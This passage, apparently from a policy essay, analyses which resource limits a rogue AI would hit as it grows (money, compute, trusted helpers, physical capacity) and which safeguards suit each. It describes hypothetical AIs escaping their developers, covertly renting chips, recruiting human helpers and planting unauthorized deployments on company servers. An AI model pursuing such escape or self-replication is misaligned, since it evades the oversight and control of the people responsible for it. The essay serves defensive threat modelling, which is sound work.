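| Physical action | Strong | Strong | Too weak for its plan | Too small to replace factories and labor | Perhaps a second trial, but not a faster one | It can hire people and rent chips, but waits for machines, tests or permits |
| None of these | Far beyond everyone else's | Strong, or unnecessary | Has machines that can build more machines | Decisive | Almost nothing | It stops trying to earn money and no longer needs to trade |

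Most of the scenarios move between rows. Karnofsky's second world starts in the money row, and Clippy moves from that row to the bottom one. The agents in Cotra's sequence start in the trust row, although they have a lot of compute and may have no money.

The compute and trust rows can be hard to tell apart, because a seller may refuse to rent hardware to an AI it doesn't trust. The difference shows once the AI finds a person to rent the hardware for it. If the AI then grows quickly, it was short of compute, but if it still can't fill important jobs, hardware sellers aren't the only ones who don't trust it.

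### How the limit moves as an AI grows

An AI that starts small and reinvests its profits will often run short of money first. Its wealth can keep doubling, but the number of willing sellers and suitable helpers probably won't.

Suppose an AI starts with $1m, enough for two units, and doubles its budget every year (these figures are invented). It can rent 1,000 processors from sellers who don't ask questions. Each unit needs one person who knows the truth, and the AI can find 150 such people.

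| The AI's budget | When it gets there | What limits it next |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | At the start | Money |
| $50m | After about 5 years and 8 months | Processors, at 100 units |
| $75m, if a large cloud company accepts it | About 7 months later | Trusted people, at 150 units |

Money is the AI's main limit for more than five years, and then the other limits follow within months. If its budget instead doubled every 45 days, it would reach $50m in about eight months and could run out of trusted people less than four weeks later. If it then found more trusted people and wanted to build a factory, it might have to wait two years, however much it spent.

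Investigators who watched this AI for its first five years would correctly conclude that it was short of money. They might then focus entirely on its bank accounts, just as hardware was about to replace money as its main limit.

The order in which an AI reaches its limits varies. A government-funded AI might run out of trusted people before it runs short of money. An AI inside its developer's systems starts with hardware and might need money only after it escapes.

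Money may become the main limit again if a rich AI loses half its funds or has to pay twice as much for chips. A new skill can also remove one limit and reveal another. If the AI in this example learned to run each unit with half as many processors, the 1,000 it could already rent would be enough for 200 units, but it would still have only 150 trusted people.

### Which safeguards fit which limit

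Checks on payments are a suitable way to restrain an AI that is short of money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that independent agents would depend on model and server providers that accept digital payments, so those providers are a natural place for checks. Authorities could also freeze the AI's funds or outlaw paying it for work.

Lowering an AI's profits can delay its growth more than a single raid. Destroying half of the copies in the earlier 42-day example, along with their savings, would set the population back by six weeks. Permanently taking 10% of their revenue would lengthen the doubling time to 60 days, so growing fiftyfold would take about 48 weeks instead of 34, a delay of 14 weeks.

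Payment controls would do far less against an AI with spare cash, and would miss most of what happens in Cotra's sequence. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that AI agents could set up an unauthorized deployment inside a company or plant malicious software on its servers. The company would be paying for the hardware as usual, so a bank would see nothing odd. The company could instead check what its own chips were running, give each agent only the permissions its task required, and keep its monitoring software on machines the agents couldn't reach.

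An AI short of compute is most vulnerable to checks on hardware. Cloud companies can verify their customers' identities, and governments can track where advanced chips go. These measures would be especially useful against an AI trying to get a large cluster to train a successor. They would do little against an AI short of money, because they would still leave more hardware on sale than it could afford.

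Hardware checks can be worth having even before they slow the AI down, because a cap on hardware limits its eventual size, while payment controls may delay its growth. In the five-year example, cutting the available processors from 1,000 to 500 would make no difference until the AI had $25m, and would then stop it at 50 units instead of 100.

When trust is the limit, people can make it harder for the AI to keep its helpers. Companies and governments could protect employees who report it, require several people to approve important decisions, and make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. These measures would be less useful against an AI that needed only ordinary paid work and didn't hide what it was.

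Licenses, inspections and restrictions on robots are suited to controlling an AI limited by its ability to act in the physical world. If it needs a factory that takes two years to build, inspectors have that long to find it. But they might never notice an AI whose plans were entirely digital.

If an AI already has a decisive technological edge, none of these controls is likely to work. People would have to act earlier, by restricting how companies develop such systems or by making sure the systems share their developers' goals.

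The company that first deploys an AI may not be able to apply the right safeguard alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that runaway copies are at the limit of what deployers can handle, because nobody has the authority to shut them all down. Cloud companies, payment companies and governments would each have to do part of the work.

In the Rogue Replication Timeline, a cloud company spots the AI through its payments, even though the AI can pay its bills. Payment checks can therefore help detect an AI even when money isn't what limits it. But the company expects to lose money by reporting what it found, so cloud companies would also need a reason to report. A government that paid for such reports might have learned about the AI before anybody sold copies of it.
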